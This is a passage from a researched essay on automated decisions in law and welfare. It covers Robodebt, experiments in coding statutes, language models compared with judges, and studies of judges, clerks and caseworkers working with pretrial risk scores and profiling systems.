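A wrong entry on a form is fraud only if the claimant meant to deceive the agency. A claimant might enter gross pay where the form required net pay, or report a wage in the week it arrived instead of the week of the work, and an investigator would ask about such errors. The agency instead treated a conflict in the records and an unanswered questionnaire as proof of intent, which extended the finding of fraud to people who had made mistakes or moved house. It had applied the rule too broadly and removed the investigator who might have noticed. Under Citron's test, the agency would have left the finding to a person because it depends on individual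 circumstances.

Staff had played some part in other fraud findings, and the agency found that about 44 per cent of those were wrong. Supporters of human involvement can point to the drop from 93 per cent, though part of it may be because staff worked on different kinds of case. Critics can reply that nearly half the findings were still wrong.

### Programmers and lawyers with the same statute

The Australian and Michigan agencies wanted to recover money, so careless or hurried design might explain their failures. The usual advice is to automate only clear laws and to put a lawyer on the team. The legal scholar Harry Surden argues that software suits areas of law, such as personal income tax, where officials have so little leeway that their decisions are predictable.

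Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, tested the advice about lawyers. They gave fifteen teams the same mix of clear and open-ended provisions from the US Bankruptcy Code and asked each to build a tool that would tell an ordinary user how the law applied to them. Five teams had one computer scientist, four had two, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. The researchers recorded more than 100 hours of work, including screens, conversations and successive versions of the code.

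Most of the tools gave wrong legal advice and made the law look stricter than it was, even when the team included a law student. The participants did not recognise the errors in their own tools, and the computer scientists in particular were too confident that people could use them. The computer scientists tended to treat the statute as a closed set of instructions, while the law students were used to weighing considerations from outside the text, and they had no method for reconciling the two approaches.

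If the tool wrongly tells someone they do not qualify, they may never apply, and no official will then see the case. A harsh mistake of this kind therefore matters more than its frequency suggests. A benefits office that made the same kind of mistake with Ruth's rule would at least send the claimant a letter they could challenge.

The experiment's participants were students with little time and no department to check their work, and fifteen teams are too few to estimate error rates reliably. But Escher and colleagues note that real developers often work to short deadlines without training in both fields, and that some contractors leave testing out of their proposals to submit lower bids. They also cite research suggesting that Robodebt's developers could have followed standards offered by lawyers and officials but preferred an efficient design that saved money, so including a lawyer on the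 team is not enough if developers can ignore the advice.

*Catala* (2021), a paper from a French-led project on a programming language for statutes, is more hopeful about teamwork. It reports that lawyers at French agencies write a detailed specification, which programmers then turn into code, often without looking at the statute again. It proposes instead that a lawyer and a programmer work together on one document that places each piece of legal text next to its code. The lawyer could then spot a missing exception while the relevant sentence is on the screen. The American results suggest that having two people work together is not enough, but those teams had no such document, and a fair comparison would give one to some of them.

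On the evidence so far, people often settle the scope of a rule badly at the first attempt. They might get it right after months of testing on real cases, which is how a careful agency would work. The regress argument predicts that new doubtful cases will keep appearing even after such testing, but fifteen short sessions with a statute could not test this prediction.

### When people know what their answer is for

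Coded rules usually need a person or a form to supply the facts. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, people supplied them differently when they knew the rule. Aparna Balagopalan and her colleagues wrote four sets of fictional rules, covering clothes at an office or school, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features, such as a high sugar content in meals. They collected 2,000 pictures or texts for each setting.

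One group of online workers only ticked the features they saw in each item, and the researchers counted any tick as a violation. A second group judged whether each item broke the rule, then picked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people assessed each item in each condition.

The first group's answers were harsher in all four settings, by an average of less than 8 percentage points for clothes and comments and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. If finding the facts and applying the rule were separate steps, the two groups should have reached much the same results, since a violation depended only on the three features. The two conditions produced significantly different judgements for 37.8 per cent of the meals, and for 63 per cent of the meals on which the first group disagreed most.

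The researchers tested whether the gap arose because people who knew the rule also knew the setting, and so had a better idea of what "short" or "large" meant. They gave a third group some of the context, for example that the clothes were for an office or a school, but still asked only about features. The gap remained.

People who knew the rule also reported fewer of the factual features in 11 of the 12 cases. Someone who thinks a dog should be allowed in the building seems less willing to call it large. Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that judging a violation is a single process that doesn't divide neatly into predicting facts and applying a rule. This is the strongest experimental support for the view that applying a rule always takes judgement.

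It is less clear which group was right, because the rules were fictional and no court had said what they meant. The second group may have read the rule more sensibly, or may have understood that the item broke it and let it pass anyway. Letting it pass would be a decision to depart from the rule rather than a judgement about its scope, and supporters of coded rules already want a person to make that decision. The experiment could have distinguished these explanations by letting people answer "yes, it breaks the rule, but I would excuse it".

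Some features also left more room for opinion than others. People can reasonably disagree about whether a dog is large, but not about whether Ruth reported her new wage within 14 days, so the results are more relevant to a box marked "serious illness" than to one marked "date of report". In a benefits office, clerks who did not know what the "serious illness" box was for would probably tick it differently from clerks who knew that it determined whether someone kept £120. It is harder to predict which group would tick it more often, because here the tick would help the claimant.

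### Language models and federal judges

Using a language model doesn't require anyone to reduce the law to code or checkboxes. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, of the University of Chicago Law School, have compared such models with American federal judges in two experiments.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an earlier study in which 31 judges decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The four versions of the case varied whether the lower court had followed precedent and whether the defendant appeared sympathetic. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and ignored sympathy, as students had done in the same experiment. The judges were influenced by sympathy rather than precedent. Rewording the instructions did not make the model behave more like the judges.

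Their second study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), compared a rule with a standard by repeating an experiment that Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had run with 61 federal judges. Participants imagined they were judges in either Wyoming or South Dakota. They had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a claim over a car accident in one of those two states. Wyoming's rule applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota's standard applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, so a judge weighs the place of the accident against matters such as where the parties live. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) published, Klerman and Spamann explain that critics expected such open standards to let judges make biased decisions, including in favour of plaintiffs.

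GPT-5 reportedly followed the law in every test, whether it had the rule or the standard, while the judges did so about half the time. According to passages from the paper quoted on the online forum Hacker News, the judges followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors.

The judges had two states to choose from, so a score of about half is roughly what they would have got by tossing a coin. It is hard to believe that most of them were wisely departing from the law, because they would then probably have departed in the same sort of case and agreed with one another. But the experiment was too small to measure the effect of a rule precisely. If about 30 judges had each version, the two groups' scores would need to differ by about 25 percentage points to be statistically significant,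 so the experiment could miss a smaller but important difference.

The perfect score is also limited evidence, because running one model many times on one dispute shows only that it is consistent on that dispute. Agreement among 61 different judges on 61 different disputes would show much more. Forum readers also suggested that GPT-5's training data might have included the original study. Others objected that federal judges usually leave such technical questions to their clerks, and that a simple accident claim involves none of the conflicting laws that make judging difficult.

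Errors are also hard to define. Posner and Saran counted any departure from the law as an error, but acknowledged that under a standard, a judge who departs from the surface reading may be using the discretion the standard allows. GPT-5's score under the South Dakota test therefore measures its agreement with one reading of "most significant relationship". The model performed similarly on both tests, which could mean that it applies standards reliably or that it turns them into rules.

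Posner and Saran doubt that people should want strict compliance from a judge. Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, quotes their argument in *Judge AI* that judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because they can depart from rules that would produce bad outcomes. Posner and Saran added that the model decided much as students did, so anyone who thinks students make worse judges must think the same of the model. *Silicon Formalism* ends by asking whether models that always follow the law are becoming better or worse than human judges.

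In an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*, Posner suggested that the models behave as they do because they learn from published opinions, which give the official reasons for decisions and leave out much of what influenced the judge. He also doubted whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its answer. In a close case, he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it".

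The argument from students is not conclusive. Judges have more experience than students, but it may have taught them to recognise a bad outcome, or only to trust their sympathies. In the war crimes case, the defendant's attractive qualities had no bearing on the legal question, so a judge swayed by them was not correcting the law for an unforeseen case. Ruth's hospital stay, however, is relevant because of the words "good reason". The experiment therefore does not show whether a model that ignored irrelevant grounds for sympathy would give proper weight to a relevant hardship.

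Independent repetitions of either study are hard to find, and language models have done worse on other tests. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) had models sit the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, with experienced members and judges as examiners. On average, the models' statements of fact were right 72 per cent of the time, but their legal reasoning was right less than 40 per cent of the time. One examiner said that an answer "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Models have improved quickly since then, so the scores may be out of date. But making a simple two-way choice and writing a reasoned decision require different abilities, so a model could do well at the first and badly at the second.

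Newer tests cover pressures that Posner and Saran did not examine. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), one model wrote arguments for both sides of a dispute and another decided it as an American, English or Irish court would. A system that ignores a sympathetic defendant might still be persuaded by a clever advocate. *JusticeAxis* (2026), a benchmark for legal judgement, places models between rigid rule application and ungrounded discretion, so it does not equate good judging with strict compliance. In *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) asks whether models can predict how ordinary people judge reasonableness. On that approach, the right answer for Ruth would be what most people think of her excuse, which is one of several contested readings of reasonableness.

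### A test on cases that do not yet exist

Supporters of coded rules can say that Robodebt broke a clear rule that software could have followed, and that a model may soon handle wording that used to need a programmer. They still have to explain why teams given the same statute so often made it harsher without noticing. Those who think applying rules always takes judgement have good evidence that people do not find the facts first and then apply a rule to them, but little evidence yet that errors would stay at an unacceptable level despite careful drafting and testing.

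People who favour giving models discretion can claim that models apply both rules and standards consistently, but a model that always follows the surface reading has not shown that it can recognise when to depart from it. An office would rely on that ability if it let a model decide about Ruth's six days at home. Supporters of human involvement can point to debts and fraud findings that went out unchecked, but a hurried reviewer might not have stopped them.

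None of the experiments tested a settled rule on cases that came up later, which is what the disagreement is about. An office could do this with Ruth's rule. It would freeze its code, then draw a random sample of 2,000 cases from the next two years, including cases that the software treated as ordinary. A panel of tribunal members would hear from the claimants and decide each case without seeing the software's answer. They would say separately whether the rule covered the case and whether to excuse the claimant, because otherwise leniency would look like a mistake about scope. A second panel would decide the same cases independently.

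Suppose the two panels disagree about the rule's scope in 60 cases. If the software disagrees with the first panel in 70, it does almost as well as another group of experienced people, and the office has settled the scope about as well as anyone could. If it disagrees in 200, the seriousness of the problem depends on how many of those cases it referred to an officer. If it referred 180, the remaining 20 might be tolerable, but if it referred only 20, the other 180 claimants would have received doubtful decisions that nobody had reason to review.

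If critics are right that unanticipated cases keep arising, disagreements should become more common the longer the code stays unchanged, as employers invent new kinds of payment. If the rate stays level, the agency's original choices have lasted. The office could also give the same files to a language model, changing irrelevant details in some copies and reversing the order of the arguments in others. It should include cases where the rule's wording conflicts with its purpose, like Fuller's truck in the park, and have the panel say which the country's law requires the decision maker to follow.

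Such a test would cost far more than checking a sample of debts against payslips, which Centrelink could have done in 2015. A few hundred payslips would have been enough to show that averaging did not work.

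## Do judges improve on a risk score?

Robodebt removed from the process the officials who might have stopped its mistakes. Many American courts instead give judges a risk score and let them depart from it. A judge who does so may know an important fact that the score leaves out, or may be making a mistake. Courts record the recommendation, the decision and whether a released defendant returned to court, so researchers can try to find out which is more common.

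### What the judge receives

A pretrial risk score is usually a sum of points for a few risk factors. Courts in more than 40 American counties use the Public Safety Assessment, which has nine, according to Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025). The factors cover age and criminal history, not race or sex, and the designers derived their weights from 750,000 past cases. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge receives a score from one to six for the risk that a defendant will miss court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of violent crime. A second formula, which reflects the county's resources and its tolerance for risk, turns the scores into a recommendation.

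The recommendation depends on policy as well as prediction. Kentucky's score ran from 0 to 24 points, and from June 2011 the state recommended that judges require no money for release from anyone who scored below 14. Before then, judges had required no money in only 32 per cent of cases. Albright calculates that a cut-off matching their existing practice would have covered only scores below 4. Kentucky's legislature wanted judges to be more lenient, and a different legislature could have used the same predictions to make them stricter.

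The predictions leave judges plenty of room to do better. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk tools, cites a survey of six pretrial tools whose accuracy was between 0.64 and 0.73 on a standard measure. A tool with a value of 0.7 gives a defendant who went on to miss court or reoffend a higher risk score than one who did not 70 times in 100, compared with 50 times by chance.

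### Kentucky and the blame for a mistake

Kentucky judges usually decided bail by telephone. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival at the jail, a court officer called the judge and described the case, and the judge decided in a few minutes. Before the 2011 law, officers could tell the judge whether the defendant's risk level was low, moderate or high. The law required them to, and added a recommendation of lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

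In 2018, Megan Stevenson, a law professor, published the first study of the law. She found that judges changed how they set bail but released only slightly more people, and that they gradually went back to their old habits.

Albright used about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013 to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. The state calculated the score in the same way throughout, but only low-risk and moderate-risk defendants gained a recommendation in June 2011. If something else had made judges more lenient then, it should have affected high-risk defendants too. Lenient bail became 50 per cent more common among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants than the comparison with high-risk defendants would predict. But some judges had not used the risk levels before the law, so part of the increase came from the score itself. Albright estimates that judges had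 used the levels in about 80 per cent of cases, and that the recommendation alone raised lenient bail by 30 to 40 per cent for defendants near the cut-off.

Albright's explanation is that judges want to avoid blame. People can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have done nothing. A recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame with the legislature, so lenient bail becomes safer for the judge even if the defendant's risk is unchanged. Albright checked this with people on minor charges who had no risk factors. Judges could tell without a score that these defendants were low risk, yet lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points among them.

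These results also fit a simpler explanation, that judges followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature's wishes, but evidence from elections favours the view that they wanted to avoid blame. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. The legislature's wishes had presumably not changed for those few weeks, but a visible mistake had become riskier for the judge.

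A judge who follows a recommendation in order to avoid blame will follow it whether it is right or wrong. The Kentucky studies therefore show that risk scores can change judges' decisions, at least for a while, but not that judges improve on the scores.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac found that the tool led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, though this effect weakened over time. They found no robust fall in reoffending.

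Judges often departed from the tool's advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that age, marital status and employment predicted more lenient sentences than the tool advised, and that Black defendants received longer ones. In a rough simulation, Stevenson and Doleac estimated that always following the tool would have meant fewer and shorter prison terms, with slightly more reoffending. They assumed that people in prison would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score.

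These departures are harder to call mistakes than similar ones in a bail court would be. A 19-year-old thief is more likely to reoffend than a 50-year-old one, so the score rates the teenager a higher risk. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, and sentencing law lets judges weigh blame and punishment as well as risk. A judge who spares the teenager may agree with the prediction and still think prison would be wrong. No such reason explains the longer sentences for Black defendants.

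In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court set conditions for using risk scores at sentencing. Eric Loomis argued that the trial judge had violated his right to due process by considering his score from COMPAS, whose maker keeps its method secret. The court allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. A judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The report containing the score must also warn the judge about the score's limits, including the secrecy of the method and doubts about its treatment of minority offenders.

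These conditions protect people from a judge who follows a score too readily, but offer little protection from one who departs from it for a bad reason.

### Sixty-two judges and their overrides

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases from a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's 62 judges received a report with two scores from one to six, a recommendation and the facts on which the scores were based. It also included information the algorithm did not use, such as the defendant's address, a description of the charges and any warning from a court officer. Judges usually decided from this report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes.

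Judges overrode the algorithm in 18 per cent of cases. They detained 12 per cent of the defendants it would have released and released 54 per cent of those it would have detained.

By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new crime, so the researchers could compare the judges' predictions with the algorithm's. They compared the two at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 13 of them miss court or face a new arrest. If only 11 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done so, the judge's overrides increased the number by two.

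The judge jailed some of those 80, so we don't know how they would have behaved if released. To estimate this, the researchers used the court's roughly random assignment of cases to judges. For all defendants below a given score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They then drew a line through the points and read off the misconduct rate at a release rate of 100 per cent.

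On this estimate, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69 per cent did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm, and they generally did better on racial fairness too.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, but they differed in how they used information it lacked. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little. They also jailed more low-risk people after another defendant who had been released was arrested for a serious violent crime. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group,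 while experience, party and legal training made no clear difference.

The claim that most judges do worse than chance is less secure than the claim that they do worse than the algorithm. The line puts misconduct at 14.7 per cent if the court had released everyone, but the rate was 15.9 per cent among the 83 per cent of defendants whom judges did release. If both figures are right, the jailed defendants would have had a rate of only about 9 per cent if released, so judges jailed the safer defendants. But the 14.7 per cent has a standard error of one point. If the true figure were two points higher, the jailed defendants would have had a rate of about 21 per cent, and judges would have been jailing the riskier ones. The comparison with the algorithm depends less on the estimate at the end of the line. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed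 for the extremes beyond that, at least 87 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

In the study, judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, but the estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to identify the top 10 per cent. It would therefore be hard to let only the best judges override the score.

### The trial in Dane County

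Kosuke Imai of Harvard and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Dane County. The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases a defendant on a promise to return to court. The judge saw the Public Safety Assessment and its recommendation in only a randomly selected half of cases.

An early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions, though there were signs that it made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues examined whether the score made the decisions more accurate, using 1,891 cases, about 40 per cent of those in the trial.

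The judge did not ignore the score. These percentages come from the counts they publish:

| Recommendation | Cash bail when the judge did not see it | Cash bail when the judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Signature bond | 15% | 11% |

The judge set cash bail in about a quarter of cases with or without the score, so seeing it had more effect on which defendants had to pay than on how many did.

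To learn whether the changes were improvements, the researchers had to account for defendants whose behaviour on a signature bond nobody saw. Randomisation made this possible. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 defendants, and the judge sees the risk score for only one group but gives 750 people in each a signature bond. Of those 750, 150 misbehave without the score and 140 with it. Because defendants were assigned to the groups at random, about the same number in each would misbehave if everyone got a signature bond. The score led the judge to release ten fewer of these defendants, so about ten more of them must face cash bail. It also led the judge to release ten more defendants who behave, so about ten fewer people face cash bail needlessly. The score has therefore prevented about 20 mistakes, however many defendants in each group would misbehave.

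Using the real figures, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's mistakes from showing the judge the risk score, whether they counted missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. The best rule they found, showing the score only for defendants with many risk factors, would have reduced the error rate by just one percentage point.

The score never decided a case on its own in the trial, so the researchers could only estimate a range for how it would have done, based on the best and worst that might have happened in the cases without an outcome. Even so, the score was clearly harsher than the judge. It recommended cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, many of them involving people who would have caused no trouble. The judge did better than the score if needless cash bail is counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date. Below that ratio, the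 researchers could not tell which was better. They also gave the same inputs to Llama 3, a language model, which was harsher than the judge too and made more mistakes.

### Why the two findings differ

Angelova and colleagues studied only judges who had the algorithm, so they did not test whether showing it to judges helps. A score could do better than judges and still not help them if they override it in the wrong cases. The findings conflict with those from Dane County on whether a score alone would do better than a judge.

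Much of it may come from the cut-off. The Dane County researchers compared the judge with the recommendation the county had chosen, which was harsher than the judge. The mid-Atlantic researchers set the algorithm to release as many people as each judge did. In this invented example, 18 of 100 defendants would miss court if released:

| Who decides (invented figures) | Cash bail | Cash bail for people who would have come back | Released people who miss court | Total mistakes |
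|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 18 | 11 | 29 |
| Score with the county's cut-off | 36 | 25 | 7 | 32 |
| Score with a cut-off matching the judge | 25 | 16 | 9 | 25 |

The same score does worse than the judge with one cut-off and better with the other. Someone with the Dane County data could check whether this happened there, because the method of Ben-Michael and colleagues works for any decision rule. Until someone does, the trial is good evidence against basing bail decisions on that county's recommendations alone, but weaker evidence that its judges predict better than the score.

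The researchers also counted outcomes differently. The mid-Atlantic researchers counted a defendant who paid money bail and went home as released, while the Dane County researchers counted cash bail as the harsh decision even if the defendant could pay it the same day. The mid-Atlantic researchers held the number of people in jail fixed and counted only misconduct among released people, while the Dane County researchers also counted every needless demand for cash as a mistake.

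Ben-Michael and colleagues assumed nothing about unseen outcomes and accepted a range. The mid-Atlantic researchers got a single figure by assuming that the line through the judges' results continued to 100 per cent. If they had assumed nothing and ignored the random assignment of cases, they could have said only that between 0 and 98 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm.

Finally, the courts themselves may differ. The mid-Atlantic judges decided from a report before the defendant appeared, and a prosecutor almost never attended, so they had little chance to learn of an unusual, decisive fact that was not in the file. A judge who hears from the defendant and a lawyer may have better reasons to depart from a score. The Dane County analysis also does not compare judges with one another, so its results could come from someone like the skilful 10 per cent.

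### Whether judges rely on the score too much

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that the evidence does not suggest judges rely on them too much. They note that judges often override the tools and that the effect in Virginia faded. They also cite an earlier review of 22 studies, which found small falls in imprisonment and reoffending, though more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

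They misstate how often Dane County judges followed the score after seeing it. In the trial's own table, agreement with the score was about 75.5 per cent when the judge had seen it, and the 70 per cent they cite is how often the judge agreed with it without having seen it. The correction supports their view that the effect is modest, since most of the agreement would have happened anyway.

Frequent overrides do not rule out automation bias, since judges may be rejecting the wrong recommendations. The Dane County trial comes closer to measuring it, because the judge saw the recommendation in some cases and not in others. In cases where the score recommended cash bail, the trial found that showing the judge the recommendation did not significantly change how many harmless defendants the judge released against its advice.

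In the mid-Atlantic city, though, the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to detain. Defendants on either side of that line were one step apart on a six-point risk scale, and their misconduct rates suggest that their risk differed much less than their release rates did. Kentucky's judges also became more lenient towards people whose low risk was already obvious. So a recommendation can influence judges beyond the information it gives them, even if they feel free to reject it. They may follow it more from fear of blame than from inattention, in which case a warning of the kind Loomis requires would address the wrong problem, because a judge who understands a score's limits can still find it safer to agree.

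### A trial that could settle it

A better trial would include several courts and many judges. Each judge would see no score in some cases, the score alone in others, and the score with a recommendation in the rest, assigned at random. Comparing the last two would separate the value of the prediction from the protection that a recommendation gives the judge. Before starting, the researchers would set a cut-off at which following the score would jail as many people as the judges do, and agree to report needless detention as well as misconduct.

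Selective labels would remain a problem where the judge would jail someone and the score would release them. In Dane County, the judge working without the score set cash bail against a recommendation of release in about 9 per cent of cases. In a trial with 10,000 decisions, that would be about 940 people. The court could release half of them by lottery, and the judge could veto a release because of a specific danger. Nobody would go to jail because of the lottery. If there were few vetoes, the court could use the behaviour of the 470 people released to estimate how the other 470 would have behaved, to within about 3.5 percentage points.

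The trial would need about 3,400 released defendants in each of its two groups to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 2.4-point difference in misconduct. Ranking individual judges would take many more. The Dane County analysis had fewer than 950 cases in each group.

Judges would also have to write down why they overrode the score or vetoed a release. "Flight risk", which was a sufficient reason in Kentucky, gives researchers nothing to check. If a judge writes that the defendant has a one-way ticket for the next morning, researchers can find out whether the ticket existed and whether judges who give reasons like that are usually right.

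## Do caseworkers catch a system's errors?

Judges often override the risk scores they see, but clerks in Polish job centres almost never changed the category their computer gave an unemployed person. Officials who check benefit claims and social workers who decide which reports of child abuse to investigate also choose whether to accept a system's answer. They have less independence than judges, and a manager may ask why they disagreed with the system.

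### Poland's three profiles

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used a program to give each unemployed person one of three profiles, which determined what help that person could receive. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, front-line staff carried out an interview on the computer, and the program gave each piece of information 0 to 8 points and calculated the profile from the total. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet, one question asked for the main obstacle to returning to work and sounded open, but the system offered only 22 answers.

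About 2 per cent of unemployed people had the first profile, 65 per cent the second and 33 per cent the third. People with the third profile were less likely to get help, and AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, disabled people and people in rural areas were more likely to be given that profile.

Clerks could change the profile but did so in only about 0.6 per cent of cases. They said they had little time and feared having to justify a change to their supervisors. Some also thought the computer was more objective than they were.

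The low rate is unlikely to mean that the program was accurate. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that it failed basic methodological standards. The data about unemployed people were unreliable, and the designers had misapplied a statistical model and fitted the formula to their assumptions instead of to the results of their analysis. According to AlgorithmWatch, 44 per cent of job centres in the government's own evaluation called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. The people who answered for the centres may not have spoken for all the clerks, but trust in the program is not the main reason clerks left its results alone.

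The effort of disagreeing is a better explanation. Suppose a clerk interviews 20 people in a seven-hour day, or 21 minutes each. If justifying a change takes 20 minutes, correcting three profiles takes an hour, the time for nearly three interviews. Leaving a wrong profile alone takes the clerk no extra time, but the unemployed person loses the help. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that officials may also follow a computer's advice to limit their own responsibility, and a Polish clerk who accepted a profile could always blame the program.

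The override rate may miss some disagreement, because clerks, like the Dutch staff Zouridis and colleagues describe, could influence the result through what they entered. For example, a Polish clerk could have picked a different answer from the list of 22. That would have helped the unemployed person but left no record that the program needed correcting.

Campaigning and a court case ended the system. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights group, collected statistics from 100 labour offices, interviewed officials and unemployed people, and called for a right to appeal against the profile. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system in the Constitutional Court, arguing mainly that parliament should have decided in a statute which data the program could use. The court agreed in 2018, and the government scrapped profiling the following year. The judges could accept that argument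 without deciding whether a clerk's power to change a profile protected anyone.

### The Dutch experiments

Polish clerks accepted the computer's answer partly because of their working conditions. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, two scholars of public administration, tested in the Netherlands whether people defer to computers even without such pressure. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance and other information that gave them reason to doubt it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. If people defer more to computers than to human experts, the first group should have followed the prediction more often.

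In three studies, of 605, 904 and 1,345 people, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no difference between how often participants followed advice from an algorithm and how often they followed the same advice from a human expert.

The Dutch results suggest that officials do not find computers uniquely persuasive, but they leave open whether busy officials will check what a computer tells them. The comparison would show no difference between the computer and the expert even if people followed bad advice from both too readily. The cockpit experiments instead compared people with and without an aid. Participants in a survey also have no queue of claimants and no supervisor.

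The second and third studies also varied the teacher's ethnic background to test selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches one's stereotypes. In the second study, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. It again made no significant difference whether an algorithm or an expert had made the prediction.

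Selective adherence would let people discriminate through an unbiased system. Suppose a program wrongly gives low ratings to 100 teachers from the majority and 100 from a minority. Reviewers follow 45 of the ratings in the majority group and 60 in the minority group, so 15 more minority teachers than majority teachers lose their jobs. An auditor who examined only the program would find that it had treated the two groups identically.

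However, the effect did not appear in the third study, the only one to sample civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that these officials were more alert to discrimination because the study took place soon after a national scandal over childcare benefits. Officials may also be fairer than the people in the earlier sample, or more careful about how they answer a survey, or the earlier result may have been a fluke. Repeating the study with civil servants several years after the scandal would help to distinguish these explanations. For now, one of two studies has found selective adherence to advice of this kind, and the one that did not is more relevant to public offices.

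### A reviewer who was not told the reason

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal concerned the tax authority, which pays the benefits. From 2013 the authority used a learned score to pick out applications that might be wrong or fraudulent. Having a nationality other than Dutch raised an applicant's score. An official then reviewed the applications with the highest scores by hand, whereas in Robodebt and in Michigan's fraud findings many decisions went out without anyone looking at the file. But according to a 2021 Amnesty International report, the official received no information about why the system had given an application a high score.

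An official who knew that a family's nationality had raised its score could have objected. Without that knowledge, the official had only a file and a suspicion, and was likely to search the papers for anything wrong. There was often something to find, because parents had to document their childcare costs in detail. The authority also applied the law so harshly that parents who had failed to pay a small part of their own contribution, or could not prove they had paid it, might have to repay a whole year's benefit.

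A review of this kind can make a useless score look accurate. Suppose 30 per cent of applications contain some small mistake, and the system flags 100 of them for reasons unrelated to mistakes. The reviewers will find problems in about 30, and their manager may conclude that the system is good at detecting fraud. They would find about the same number in 100 files picked at random, but the office won't know this unless it also checks some files that the system did not flag.

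The affair harmed tens of thousands of families, many of whom fell into debt, and the Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021. The score was only one cause. Many parents came under suspicion because the authority was investigating their childminding agency, and the repayment rule would have been harsh however parents were selected. The affair is therefore weak evidence about how often reviewers miss a score's mistakes, but it is good evidence that manual review can fail to protect people when officials know only that a file is suspicious and the rules give them little room to forgive an error.

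Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, a tool that assessed welfare applications and flagged those an investigator should examine. The city consulted experts and people on welfare, left nationality out of the model and tested it for bias. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported in 2025 that an early version had wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch citizens, and that the developers had adjusted the training data to correct this. When the city tried the new version on real applications in 2023, the model was instead more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens, and also women. It was no better than the city's caseworkers at picking out the right applications. Amsterdam ended the pilot that year.

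No caseworker reviewing a single Smart Check file could have seen this fault. A wrongly flagged woman looks like any other honest applicant, and the pattern appears only when somebody compares hundreds of results. Amsterdam found it because the city measured the model's mistakes before relying on it. An office that relies on its caseworkers to catch errors will at best find those visible in a single file, such as a missing hospital stay.

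### The faulty score in Allegheny County

A technical fault in a child-welfare scoring system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see what officials do with wrong scores. Call workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20 for most calls. The score estimated how likely the county was to place a child outside the home, or to receive another report about the child. The model that produced it used hundreds of details from public records, such as earlier contact with child welfare or the criminal courts. If a child's placement score was 18 or more, the screen showed "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

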